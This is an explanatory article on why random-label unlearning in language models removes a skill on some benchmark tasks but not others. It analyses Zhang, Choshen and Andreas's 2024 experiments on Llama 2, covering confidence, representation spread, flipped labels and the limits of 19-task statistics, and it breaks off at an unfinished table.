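# Why Unlearning a Skill Generalises on Some Tasks and Not on Others

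## What it means for forgetting to generalise, and the explanations on offer

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a trained model has learned without retraining it from scratch. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, may want to do this because a person asks them to delete her data, a publisher objects that a model reproduces its books, or a model has an ability they don't want it to have. One simple method is to take questions the model answers well and train it further on random answers to them, until it does no better than guessing. The forgetting generalises if the model then also does no better than guessing on new questions of the same kind. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2024) found that the extent of this generalisation varies widely between tasks, and the reason is still unsettled.

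Suppose a developer wants a model to lose its skill at school science. She collects 1,000 science questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and trains the model to guess on them. A user then asks a question that wasn't in the training set, such as whether plants take in carbon dioxide or helium to make sugar. If the model guesses here too, forgetting has generalised. If it picks carbon dioxide as reliably as before, the training has changed its answers to the 1,000 questions but hasn't removed the skill.

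### What fine-tuning changes

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. Pre-training sets the weights by adjusting them to predict each next token in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a small, chosen set of examples. At each step, an algorithm calculates how to change every weight slightly to make the wanted answer more probable, then applies those changes.

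This procedure updates weights that the model uses for every question, so a step taken for one question can change its answers to others. This is how fine-tuning on correct answers improves a model on questions outside the training set, and it gives some reason to expect that forgetting will spread too.

A researcher can score a two-choice question without having the model write anything, by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two answers and counting the likelier one as its choice. Suppose the model gives the right answer, "carbon dioxide", a probability of 0.6 and the wrong answer, "helium", 0.2, with the rest going to other wordings. The right answer then has 75% of the two answers' combined probability. This share, measured before any forgetting, is the model's *confidence* on the question. For some purposes it is easier to use the *margin*, which is the log-probability of the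 right answer minus that of the wrong one, here about 1.1. The model gets the question right if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative.

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. If training lowers the margin on the plant question from 1.1 to 0.1, the model loses nearly all of its preference for the correct answer but is still marked correct. A further drop to −0.1 means it is marked wrong, although the margin has barely changed.

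In *random-label fine-tuning*, the developer pairs each question in her *forget set* (the 1,000 examples) with either the right or the wrong answer, picked at random. If she picks again on each pass through the data, training pushes the model towards giving both answers equal probability. *Flipped-label fine-tuning* always pairs each question with the wrong answer, so it pushes the model beyond equal probability and towards favouring the wrong answer.

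The model could meet either demand by memorising an answer to each question separately. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) describes how image classifiers reach zero error on randomly labelled training pictures while not generalising at all. Random labels contain no pattern, so the network has to store them picture by picture. Those classifiers learned from random labels alone and had no earlier skill to lose, so the parallel with a pre-trained language model is loose. Still, it shows that a network can store a great many exceptions. Fine-tuning might teach the science model 1,000 exceptions and leave the way it answers everything else unchanged, or it might change how the model answers questions in general.

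### Chance level

Complete forgetting means an accuracy of 50% on two-choice questions, not zero, because guessing is right half the time. To pick the wrong answer every time, a model would still have to distinguish it from the right one.

The plant question cannot settle anything alone, since a model that guesses has an even chance of getting it right, so the test needs a large set of new questions like it. On 1,000 questions, a model that only guesses will score within about three percentage points of 50% about 95% of the time. On 100 questions, the range is about ten points either way, so a score of 57% would be compatible with guessing on the smaller test but not on the larger one.

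Zhang and colleagues measure forgetting on new questions in two ways:

forget gap = accuracy after forgetting − 1/2

forget ratio = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after forgetting) / (accuracy after fine-tuning − 1/2)

"Fine-tuning" in the second formula means an earlier round of training on correct answers, which shows how well the model can do the task. A *forget gap* of 0 means the model is at chance level. A *forget ratio* of 1 means the model has lost all of its above-chance accuracy, and a ratio of 0 means it has lost none. The same gap can go with very different ratios. Suppose a model scores 55% after forgetting, which is a gap of five points. If it scored 95% before, the ratio is 0.89 and the method has nearly worked. If it scored 56% before, the ratio is only 0.17, and the gap is small mostly because the model had little to forget.

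### Representations

The model turns a question into probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The list at a given layer is the model's *representation* of the text, and we can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Texts with similar content tend to have points near each other. A task is then a cloud of points, one for each question. Questions that follow one template might form a tight cloud, while science questions, which range over plants, magnets and tides, might form a loose one.

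The usual measure of looseness is the *total variance*, the average squared distance of the points from their centre. It equals the sum of the variances along every dimension, which is the trace of the covariance matrix. Computing it requires only the questions and the model, not the right answers.

### Skills, facts and passages

*Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) lists memorised text, private facts and hazardous capabilities as targets of unlearning in language models. Generalisation means something different for each.

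When a model is meant to forget a memorised passage, the target is one string of words, and the test is whether the model can still produce it. With a fact, the developer must decide how far the forgetting should extend. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The new cases for a fact are new wordings of it and its consequences. A *capability*, or skill, is the ability to answer new questions of one kind correctly. Its new cases have different answers and may not share any facts, as with a question about plants and a question about magnets.

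Facts and skills are hard to separate cleanly, because answering science questions takes both. If a model answers the plant question from a stored fact about plants, training on random answers about magnets may not affect that answer. Findings about single facts are therefore at most suggestive about skills, and direct evidence on skills comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues.

Forgetting can also spread too far. The developer wants it to reach the 1,001st science question but not history, so if the science model begins to guess on history questions, that is a side effect. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on generalisation in unlearning mostly examined whether behaviour on non-targeted tasks stays the same. A model so damaged that it guessed at everything would have a perfect forget ratio on science, so a high ratio alone does not show that unlearning removed only the chosen skill.

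This kind of damage also occurs when nobody intends a model to forget. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) studies what models lose during post-training, the training that follows pre-training. It counts the questions that a model answered correctly before post-training and incorrectly after, because remembering one fact does not make up for losing another. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) places deliberate unlearning and unintended loss on a single spectrum. That seems right for the weights, which change by the same kind of step in both cases.

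### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

"Unlearning" originally had a narrower meaning. Researchers took it up largely in response to the European Union's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask companies to erase their personal data. They aimed to remove the influence of that data from a model already trained on it, and judged success against a model retrained from scratch without the data. Bogen and colleagues describe how work on generative models then widened the term to also cover suppressing unwanted content in a model's output. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey by Lizzo and Heck (2026), uses this broader sense, defining unlearning as the selective removal of information while keeping the model generally useful.

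Yoon and colleagues argue that "machine unlearning" should return to its narrow meaning of removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, judged by comparison with a model retrained without that data. They would describe a drop in accuracy on questions about biological or chemical hazards as capability suppression. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses another term, "capability shaping", for reducing unwanted capabilities without harming wanted ones.

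Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, also propose two terms, but assign them almost the other way round. They call the removal of particular examples' influence "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removal that extends beyond the forget set to the whole behaviour that the examples represent. They give the example of a model that classifies shapes. Retraining it without two of the circles in its training data successfully untrains those two, but the model will still recognise them because it learned the concept of a circle from the others.

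If the developer had left the 1,000 questions out of the science model's training data, the model would probably still answer most of them, and the plant question too, because it learned science from textbooks, encyclopaedias and many other sources. A model that guesses on these questions has therefore moved away from the retrained model, by the standard of Yoon and colleagues. The developer is at least pursuing the right kind of goal by the standard of Triantafillou and colleagues, but their formal definition requires a complete set of training examples that carry the behaviour. They exclude general capabilities such as edge detection (finding outlines in images) because no natural set of examples exists for them. Answering science questions seems to be a similar case.

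Researchers usually have no retrained model to compare with when they study unlearning a skill, so they use chance-level performance as the baseline. For this work, unlearning is best defined broadly, as changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen skill, fact or text. This definition does not require that the knowledge be removed from the weights.

### Four explanations

Zhang and colleagues proposed that forgetting might generalise on some tasks and not on others because of the model's confidence and how spread out its representations are. Fragility and dataset quality are other possible explanations.

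Some capabilities may be fragile in themselves, meaning that small changes to the weights destroy them, whatever data caused the changes. The model would then fail on the plant question because almost any further training would have upset its science, and the random answers would matter little as answers about science. If this is correct, adding random noise to the weights should ruin the same tasks on which forgetting generalises. (The word has a second use in the literature. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* applies it to changes made by fine-tuning that later training easily reverses, which concerns how long a change lasts and not how robust a task is.)

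The differences between tasks may instead come from flaws in the datasets. Some datasets contain wrong answer keys, and others contain wording that gives the right answer away. A model can score well on the second kind without the skill the dataset is meant to test, and when it "forgets", it may lose only a shallow cue. If this explanation is right, correcting the errors and removing the cues should shrink the differences.

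A more mechanical explanation is the model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues reason that where the model strongly prefers its answers, overcoming that preference may take a larger change to the weights. If spillover from unlearning lowered every answer's margin over the alternatives by 1, an answer with a margin of 0.5 would change, but one with a margin of 3 would not. Forgetting should therefore generalise most on the tasks where the model was least confident beforehand.

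The remaining explanation is that forgetting generalises more when a task's representations lie close together. The model then treats the task's questions much alike, so a weight change that alters the answer to one will tend to alter the answers to its neighbours. If the representations are spread out, the plant question may be too far from the 1,000 for the change to affect it. This explanation predicts more generalisation on tasks with a small total variance.

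These explanations can all be true together, and they are sometimes hard to distinguish. A task on which most margins are small will lose accuracy under almost any disturbance of the weights, so low confidence may be what makes it fragile. A wrong answer key lowers measured confidence, because the model gets no credit for preferring the correct answer. A dataset written to a template may have both a tight cloud and an obvious cue. If forgetting correlates with low confidence across a set of tasks, that alone does not rule out any of the other three explanations. Separating them takes experiments that change one property of a task while holding the others fixed.

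## The main experiment: random labels on nineteen tasks

Zhang and colleagues presented their experiment at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024. They applied the same procedure to a wide range of skills in one model, so that any differences in forgetting would come from the skills and not from the method. They used the 7-billion-weight base version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. A base model has had pre-training but not the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. They report 21 tasks but name only 19, the same 19 listed in their table of results.

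The tasks are public benchmarks, sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Four test commonsense reasoning (including school science), three test reading comprehension, one tests mathematics, and one tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements. The other ten come from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language-understanding tests. Several of these ten test entailment, which is whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A dog is asleep on the sofa" entails "An animal is asleep", but not "The dog had a long walk".

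### The procedure

Zhang and colleagues first turned every task into a choice between two answers. Where a benchmark offers more than two, they kept the right answer and one random wrong answer. They took the model's choice to be the answer with the higher average likelihood per token, so that long answers weren't penalised for having more tokens. They removed test questions that also occurred in the training data, left out very long items, and used at most 1,000 questions each for training, validation and testing.

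The first round of training uses the correct answers. It ends after 100 epochs (passes through the training questions), or earlier if the model answers 99% of them correctly. The researchers keep the version that did best on the validation questions. In the second round, they train that version further on the same questions with random labels, choosing randomly between the right and wrong answer to each question again every epoch. This round ends after 100 epochs, or earlier if accuracy on the test questions falls below 50%.

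Over 100 epochs, the question about plants would appear about 50 times with "carbon dioxide" and about 50 times with "helium", so the model has no fixed answer to memorise. The effect is easiest to see if we treat the model as choosing between these two answers alone. Let *c* be its confidence, the share of the probability on the right answer. A training step on the right answer raises the margin by an amount proportional to 1 − *c*, and a step on the wrong answer lowers it by an amount proportional to *c*. Each label comes up half the time, so the average push on the margin is proportional to

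½(1 − *c*) − ½*c* = ½ − *c*

The push is −0.25 at a confidence of 0.75. It weakens as confidence falls and reaches zero at 0.5, where the model gives both answers equal probability.

Once the model is indifferent on all the training questions, further training has no systematic effect that could generalise to new ones. If the margins on new questions have shrunk by then but are still positive, the model still gets those questions right. The results below are all accuracies, so they don't reflect this change.

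The outcome also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that a large enough rate can always cause forgetting. For the second round they chose a rate of 0.0001, at which forgetting happened gradually over several epochs. When they report that forgetting doesn't generalise on a task, they mean at this rate and within 100 epochs.

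The learning rate in the first round was 0.003, 30 times higher. Because they capped the size of the gradient at 1, a step of plain gradient descent can't move the weights further than the learning rate. They trained on three questions at a time, so a full second round on 1,000 questions takes about 33,400 steps and can move the weights by at most 3.3 units. The first round could cover that distance in little more than three epochs. The steps of the second round also partly cancel, because the same question pulls the weights one way in one epoch and the other way in the next.

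After the second round, accuracy on some tasks stayed close to where correct fine-tuning had left it. On others it fell below the level of the original pre-trained model, in some cases to 50%. On tasks in between, the model lost some accuracy but kept part of what the first round had added. Zhang and colleagues find these in-between tasks interesting because the model seems unable to forget something it has only just learned. They compare this to hysteresis in physics, as when a piece of iron stays partly magnetic after the magnetising field is removed. Their settings may account for some of the effect, though, because they used a much smaller step size to make the model forget than to make it learn.

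### Accuracy after forgetting

The appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper has the accuracy on new questions after the second round, both for the main runs with up to 1,000 training questions and for a smaller run with 100. Sorted by the main result, the figures are:

| Task | What the model has to decide | After forgetting, 1,000 examples | After forgetting, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | whether a sentence with its pronoun replaced follows from the original | 0.97 | 0.97 |
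| ARC Easy | school science questions | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| CREAK | whether a claim about a person or thing is true | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| ToxiGen | whether a statement is hateful | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| SciQ | science questions | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| PIQA | how to do everyday physical tasks | 0.69 | 0.71 |
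| WSC | what a pronoun refers to | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| PubMedQA | questions about medical abstracts | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| MathQA | mathematical word problems | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ARC Challenge | harder school science questions | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions about a passage | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 0.50 | 0.71 |
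| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| CB | whether a claim follows from a short passage | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| COPA | the likelier cause or effect of an event | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| WiC | whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The model ends at chance on eight tasks and stays above chance on the other eleven. On ARC Easy, it still answers 86% of new questions correctly after up to 100 epochs of training on random answers to similar questions. Zhang and colleagues report that the models did learn to give near-random answers to the training questions. They also note that training on correct answers to the same questions generalises well, since accuracy on new questions almost always rose in the first round. These results don't explain why the model generalises so much from correct labels but, on some tasks, so little from random ones.

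Subtracting 0.50 from these accuracies gives the forget gap, which is 0.36 for ARC Easy and 0.06 for MathQA. MathQA's small gap could mean that the model forgot most of its mathematics or that it never knew much. The forget ratio distinguishes the two, but it becomes unstable when the starting accuracy is close to chance. In the earlier example, the model was at 55% after forgetting. If a different sample of test questions had put it at 53%, the ratio would rise from 0.89 to 0.93 for a starting accuracy of 95%, but from 0.17 to 0.50 for a starting accuracy of 56%.

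The eight scores of exactly 0.50 partly reflect the stopping rule. Training ended as soon as test accuracy fell below 50%, so no task could finish far below that level. Tasks that fell below 50% in epoch 3 look the same in the table as tasks that did so in epoch 98, and a task that would have done so in epoch 101 counts as one on which forgetting didn't fully generalise. The number of epochs needed to reach chance would have been a finer measure.

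The stopping rule also makes it easier to reach 0.50 on a small test. A model with a long-run accuracy of 55% has about a one in seven chance of scoring below 50% on 100 questions, and less than a one in a thousand chance on 1,000 questions. Under the rule, the model can be tested up to a hundred times, once per epoch. These scores are far from independent, because the test questions stay the same and the model changes little between epochs, but a single unlucky epoch can end the run and record complete forgetting. The result is therefore most reliable for tasks with large test sets.

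### Commonsense and entailment

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models retain commonsense tasks better than grammar and entailment tasks. The table only loosely supports this. After forgetting, the four tasks they class as commonsense average about 0.70, and the ten from GLUE and SuperGLUE average 0.62. Six of those ten end at chance, compared with one of the four commonsense tasks.

The exceptions are large. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge are both sets of school science questions from the same collection, yet the model keeps 86% on one and falls to 50% on the other. RTE and MultiNLI both ask whether one sentence follows from another, and they end at 0.50 and 0.79. WNLI, also framed as an entailment task, ends at 0.97, the highest figure in the table. This is odd enough to raise suspicion about the dataset, which is a question for the audits of these benchmarks.

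The difference between the groups also depends on how the tasks are sorted. In COPA, the model picks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another ("The man broke his toe. Was it because he got a hole in his sock, or because he dropped a hammer on his foot?"). This takes everyday knowledge, so COPA could just as well be called a commonsense task. Moving it to the commonsense group lowers that group's average to 0.66 and raises the average of the remaining nine tasks to 0.64, so the difference nearly disappears.

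These comparisons use final accuracy. Comparing forget ratios could favour the original summary more, because the tasks started from different levels. Still, the spread within each group is several times the difference between the groups, so knowing that a task is about commonsense or entailment doesn't help a developer much in predicting whether random labels will remove the skill.

Zhang and colleagues found that a task's difficulty, measured by accuracy after correct fine-tuning, did not consistently predict forgetting in either direction. Their main example against the rule that harder tasks are harder to forget is ARC, where the model forgets the Challenge set but not the easier of the two science sets. That pair fits the opposite rule, that easier tasks are harder to forget, but the tasks as a whole do not. Confidence and the spread of representations predicted forgetting better, though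 both relationships were weak.

### Random labels from another task

In the next test, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on random labels for one task and measured its accuracy on another. They did this for various pairs of tasks and arranged the forget ratios in a grid, with a row for each training task and a column for each test task.

How much the model forgot depended mostly on the task it was tested on, and much less on which task supplied the random labels. On many tasks, random labels from other tasks caused more forgetting than the task's own random labels. For example, a model trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions accurately, but its answers on entailment tasks became random.

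This would be surprising if forgetting spread from the training questions to whatever the model represents most similarly. Two science questions should have more in common with each other than with a question about entailment, so forgetting should affect science first. The grid fits better with fragility or low confidence as the explanation, since both are properties of the tested task alone. The spread of representations could still play a part if the effect depends on how spread out the tested task's representations are, rather than on how close they are to those of the training task.

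Zhang and colleagues don't say which model each of these runs started from. In the single-task experiment, the model first learns a task from correct answers and then trains on random labels for it. For the grid, they write only that they trained on random labels from one task and tested on another. If the model had already learned the tested task from correct answers, a low score means that it forgot the task. If it had learned only the task that supplied the random labels, it may never have been good at the tested task.

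Suppose the pre-trained model scores 55% on an entailment task and correct fine-tuning on that task would bring it to 85%. A model that has only trained on science questions might still score 55% on entailment. Measured against the 85%, this gives

(0.85 − 0.55) / (0.85 − 0.50) = 0.86

which looks like nearly complete forgetting although the model has lost nothing. The same thing would happen whichever other task it had trained on, so the whole column would show high ratios. Tasks that the model already did well before any fine-tuning would have low ratios all the way down. The grid would then show which tasks need their own fine-tuning, and its columns would matter more than its rows for that reason alone. Comparing the scores with those of the pre-trained model would settle it.

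Even if the forgetting is real, it might come from the further training and not from the randomness of the labels. One could test this by training on the other task's correct answers for the same number of steps and checking whether performance on entailment drops as much. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) includes a small comparison of this kind using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. One model trained on Amazon product reviews with correct labels, the other on reviews with deliberately wrong ones. They then scored 48.7% and 48.8% on IMDB film reviews, and 3.3% and 4.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These similar scores are only weak evidence that the correctness of the labels matters little for other tasks, because two models that both fail would score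 alike whatever effect their labels had. Both did no better than guessing on the film reviews, which are either positive or negative, and solved almost none of the mathematics problems.

Zhang and colleagues also found that random labels on commonsense tasks generally caused the most forgetting on other tasks. This may simply be because those runs lasted longer. They don't specify whether the stopping rule in these runs depended on performance on the training task or the tested task. If it was the training task, a run on CoLA would end as soon as the model reached chance on CoLA, perhaps after a few epochs, while a run on ARC Easy would continue for all 100. The model would then have taken many more steps on ARC Easy, which would probably do more damage to its performance on other tasks. Run length can't explain why performance on some tasks survives training on their own random labels but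 drops more after training on another task's, because the runs with their own labels already last the full 100 epochs.

Some independent evidence, from training without corrupted labels, suggests that models retain commonsense better than other things. Harmon and colleagues measured what models forget during instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, forgetting ranged from 3.7% to 7.0% on common-sense questions and from 11.7% to 16.5% on questions about culture. This fits the view that tasks differ in how well they survive training in general. However, instruction tuning is very different from training on random labels, and Harmon and colleagues' "common sense" category may not cover the same skills as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

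### Flipped labels and other models

Random labels only push the model towards indifference, so forgetting may have failed to generalise on ARC Easy and similar tasks because the push was too weak. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the grid with flipped labels, which always pair the question with its wrong answer. In the two-answer simplification, this makes the push on the margin proportional to −*c* instead of ½ − *c*. At a confidence *c* of 0.75, flipped labels push three times as strongly as random labels. At 0.5, random labels exert no push, but flipped labels still push with a strength of 0.5.

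A model that fully adopts the flipped labels should get wrong what it used to get right, so its accuracy should fall from *a* to 1 − *a*. Zhang and colleagues adjust the ratio accordingly:

forget ratio (flipped) = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after forgetting) / (2 × accuracy after fine-tuning − 1)

A model that falls from 95% to 5% has a ratio of 1, and one that falls from 95% to 50% has a ratio of 0.5. The second model would score 1 on the original measure, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. The pattern across tasks can still be compared, and Zhang and colleagues report that it was the same: tasks that kept their accuracy under random labels also kept it under flipped ones. They conclude that the differences between tasks come from how fine-tuning interacts with the tasks, not from the choice of random labels.

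Flipped labels are one of the paper's more useful controls because they keep pushing the model towards wrong answers after it becomes indifferent. Small leftover margins that random labels could not remove therefore don't fully explain why skills like school science survive. The control doesn't cover other kinds of unlearning, though, because flipped-label training is still fine-tuning on answers, one question at a time. Zhang and colleagues did not try gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of an unwanted response, or methods that alter the model's representations.

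They also ran the random-label grid on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and is slightly weaker than Llama 2, and on GPT-2, an older model with 124 million. Both reached lower accuracy after fine-tuning on correct labels, but the trends in the forget ratio were broadly the same. The differences between tasks are therefore unlikely to be specific to Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues compare the grids by eye and give no correlation between them, so it is hard to know how closely the grids agree. The ratio is least reliable for GPT-2, because that model will be near chance on more of the tasks to begin with.

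### One hundred examples instead of 1,000

Zhang and colleagues ruled out too little training data as the main explanation for poor generalisation. More examples with correct labels usually help a model to generalise, and more examples with random labels might do the same. But when they repeated the experiment with 100 examples for each task, they found a similar level of forgetting.

Their table supports this for some tasks but not for others. On the eleven tasks where the model stays above chance in the main experiment, accuracy after forgetting averages 0.74 with 100 examples and 0.75 with 1,000. The other eight tasks average 0.63 with 100 examples and end at 0.50 with 1,000. BoolQ changes most, from 0.77 with 100 examples to 0.50 with 1,000. If Zhang and colleagues had run only the smaller experiment, BoolQ would have looked like one of the tasks where the model stays above chance, alongside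 MRPC and ToxiGen.

Picking out those eight tasks exaggerates the effect somewhat, because they reached the lowest possible score in one run and were almost bound to score higher in the other. Counting all 19 tasks avoids this problem. Eight of them reach 0.50 with 1,000 examples, and none does with 100. The average over all 19 falls from 0.69 with 100 examples to 0.65 with 1,000. So the amount of training seems to matter, but mainly for tasks the model was going to forget anyway. ARC Easy rises from 0.84 to 0.86, which gives no reason to think that 10,000 examples would lower it.

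On MultiNLI, the model forgot much more from less data, the opposite of the expected pattern. Its accuracy ended at 0.61 with 100 examples and 0.79 with 1,000. This may be chance, since the table gives only one figure for each task and setting, with no range over repeated runs. An 18-point difference in the unexpected direction is a reason not to read much into smaller differences. The table also omits the fine-tuned accuracies for the 100-example runs, so readers can't calculate their forget ratios.

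More importantly, the two runs differ in training steps as well as in number of examples. Both used three questions per step and lasted at most 100 epochs, so the run on 100 questions had at most about 3,400 steps, against 33,400 for the run on 1,000. It could therefore move the weights only a tenth as far. The model may have kept its accuracy on BoolQ because it trained on too few different questions or because training stopped too soon. To separate these explanations, one could keep the number of steps roughly equal by training on 100 questions for 1,000 epochs, or on 1,000 questions for ten. The problem is less serious for tasks the model retained in both settings, since neither more questions nor more steps made it forget them.

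### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication of this experiment on a newer model. Zhang's 2025 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has the same title and abstract as the paper. So the direct evidence comes from three models, the newest of them from 2023. Stronger models will probably be more confident on many of these tasks, and if confidence protects a skill, forgetting should generalise less in those models.

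Other researchers have since examined how far forgetting spreads, using different methods and mostly different targets. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) tests whether forgetting extends beyond the forget set for a book, a collection of online comments and material on hazardous biology, using models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For the book, it repeats the unlearning with four random seeds, a check the 2024 table lacks, and gets consistent results. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) deals with facts about historical events, and there too the outcome varies with the target. One method brought a Llama model's score on questions about the Challenger disaster from 100% to 0, but only to 76% on questions about the Salem witch trials. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses no random labels and studies models that forget parts of an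 artificial grammar when fine-tuning data leaves them out.

Yoon and colleagues want tests of this general kind to become standard. They think developers who claim to have removed the influence of some training data should test the capabilities the model may have gained from it, using tasks that reuse no prompts from the forget set. For mathematical reasoning, that means testing the model on new kinds of problems.

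*Reveal and Release* (2025) is the later study closest to the 2024 experiment, because it targets a skill. Its forget set is 1,009 answers that the model itself wrote to problems from MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises. The training also used a second dataset to preserve other abilities. Afterwards, the model kept its ability in mathematics but solved none of the held-out problems in MBPP+, a stricter version of MBPP, on its first attempt. The forgetting clearly extended to new problems. But a program counts as a solution only if all of it works, so a model that makes one small error in every program will score zero even if it retains most of its programming knowledge. With that much knowledge left, it would probably still pick the right answer to a two-choice question.

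## Correlation and theory: confidence and the spread of representations

If developers could predict how far forgetting will spread, they would know whether random labels are worth trying on a given skill. A good predictor might also point to the cause. Zhang and colleagues tested three possible predictors: task difficulty, the model's confidence, and the spread of its representations. They plotted each against the forget ratio, with one point per task.

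### Three predictors

Difficulty did not consistently predict forgetting in the main experiment, but the comparison is biased because the researchers use fine-tuned accuracy both to measure difficulty and to calculate the forget ratio. For example, if a task ends at 70% accuracy after forgetting, its forget ratio is 0.33 when they measure its fine-tuned accuracy as 80%, but 0.50 when they measure it as 90%. Measurement errors therefore tend to make easy tasks look more forgettable. If easy tasks really do tend to resist forgetting, as ARC Easy does, that pattern would be harder to see in the plot.

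Zhang and colleagues describe the result for confidence in three ways. In the abstract, they say that confidence weakly predicts forgetting, with low confidence going with more generalisation. In the body, they call it "partially predictive". In the conclusion, they list it with difficulty as something that does not predict forgetting. The safest reading is probably the mildest one, that the plot slopes the expected way but the points scatter widely around the slope.

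It is also unclear which model they measured. The abstract refers to the model's initial predictions, which suggests the pre-trained model. But the body refers to confidence before the forgetting procedure, which could equally mean the model after its first round of training on correct answers. Confidence could be very different in the two models.

On a two-choice question, a model prefers the right answer when its confidence in that answer is above one half. Apart from differences in how one scores long answers, confidence therefore determines correctness. Zhang and colleagues go too far when they argue that confidence is distinct from difficulty because a model's confidence in the right answer need not correlate with whether it gets the question right. Average confidence can still differ between tasks with the same accuracy. For example, a model may get 90% of questions right on two tasks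 while its average confidence is 0.6 on one and 0.9 on the other.

The third predictor is the total variance of the representations, which Zhang and colleagues measured at the last token of each question, before any answer. Tasks with a smaller total variance had higher forget ratios, and they took this as a sign that "broader" tasks are harder to forget. Total variance is the only one of the three predictors that they call predictive in both the abstract and the conclusion. But the measurement is at the second-to-last layer according to the text, and at the fifth layer from the end according to the plot's caption. Variance can differ a good deal between layers, so anyone trying to repeat the result would have to try both.

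### How much nineteen tasks can show

The paper's text describes these relationships in words and gives no correlation coefficients. Even with coefficients, 19 tasks would provide limited evidence. With that many, a correlation must exceed about 0.46 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between tasks. Testing three predictors calls for a higher threshold, and the simplest correction for multiple tests raises it to about 0.54.

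A null result on 19 tasks means little. If the true correlation between confidence and forgetting were 0.4, an experiment of this size would fail to reach significance at the 5% level about six times in ten. If the experiment found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.78. The data could hardly establish the claim, implied in the paper's conclusion, that variance is a better predictor than confidence.

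These calculations assume the 19 tasks are independent, but some are related. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge come from one collection, and several others are versions of the same entailment problem. Eight tasks also share a forget ratio of 1 because the stopping rule ended their runs at chance, so the plot cannot show whether those with lower confidence reached chance sooner. The calculations therefore roughly compare the eight tasks that reached chance with the eleven that didn't.

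### Single questions

Zhang and colleagues found that neither confidence nor any of their other measures correlated with which individual questions within a task the model forgot. If low confidence makes a task easy to forget because weak preferences are easy to overturn, the model should also forget the questions it was least sure about first. They suggest that other effects, not yet identified, dominate at the level of individual questions.

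In the caption of their plot of the correlation across tasks, Zhang and colleagues write that models forget more of the examples they were already unsure about. But the plot shows only task averages, and their own analysis of examples did not find this pattern. A relationship between task averages can hold even if there is no similar relationship between examples. Entailment tasks might have low average confidence and, for a separate reason, be easy to forget, while within each entailment task the model loses confident and unconfident answers at the same rate. Low confidence would then indicate the kind of task but not cause the forgetting.

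They did find one pattern among individual questions. Those that the model relearned first tended to be the ones it had forgotten last. To test this, they made the model forget a task, then trained it again on the correct answers, at a lower learning rate so that it wouldn't relearn everything in one epoch. For each question, they recorded the first epoch in which confidence fell to 0.6 during forgetting and the first in which it rose to 0.6 during relearning. The relationship was weak but consistent across the tasks they plotted.

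This pattern may have a simple explanation. Suppose confidence on one question drops below 0.6 in epoch 20 and settles at 0.50, while on another it drops below 0.6 only in epoch 95 and ends training at 0.59. The second question is forgotten last and will be relearned first because its confidence has less far to rise. Zhang and colleagues make a related suggestion, that the order reflects the model's starting state more than anything about the questions. They also excluded questions that the model never forgot or never relearned, and tasks with too few questions remaining, so we can conclude little from the result about the answers that survived all 100 epochs.

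In other settings, learning dynamics can be informative about single questions. Kang et al. (2025), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, studied ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions to mathematical problems. They measured how accurately a model answers training problems before it starts to memorise their solutions, and found that this accuracy indicates whether its answers to single problems withstand changes in wording. They took this measure during training, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured confidence before training. Tracking how each question's margin changes in the first few epochs of forgetting might therefore be more informative about single questions than confidence was.

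### What random labels do to one margin

The earlier two-answer simplification can also show how a margin should change over many epochs. It is a simplified model and not one that Zhang and colleagues propose. If *m* is the margin on a question, the logistic function gives the confidence:

*s*(*m*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*))

which is ½ at a margin of zero and approaches 1 as the margin grows. The average push from random labels is then ½ − *s*(*m*), and the push from flipped labels is −*s*(*m*), both multiplied by the step size.

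| Margin | Confidence | Average push from random labels | Push from flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
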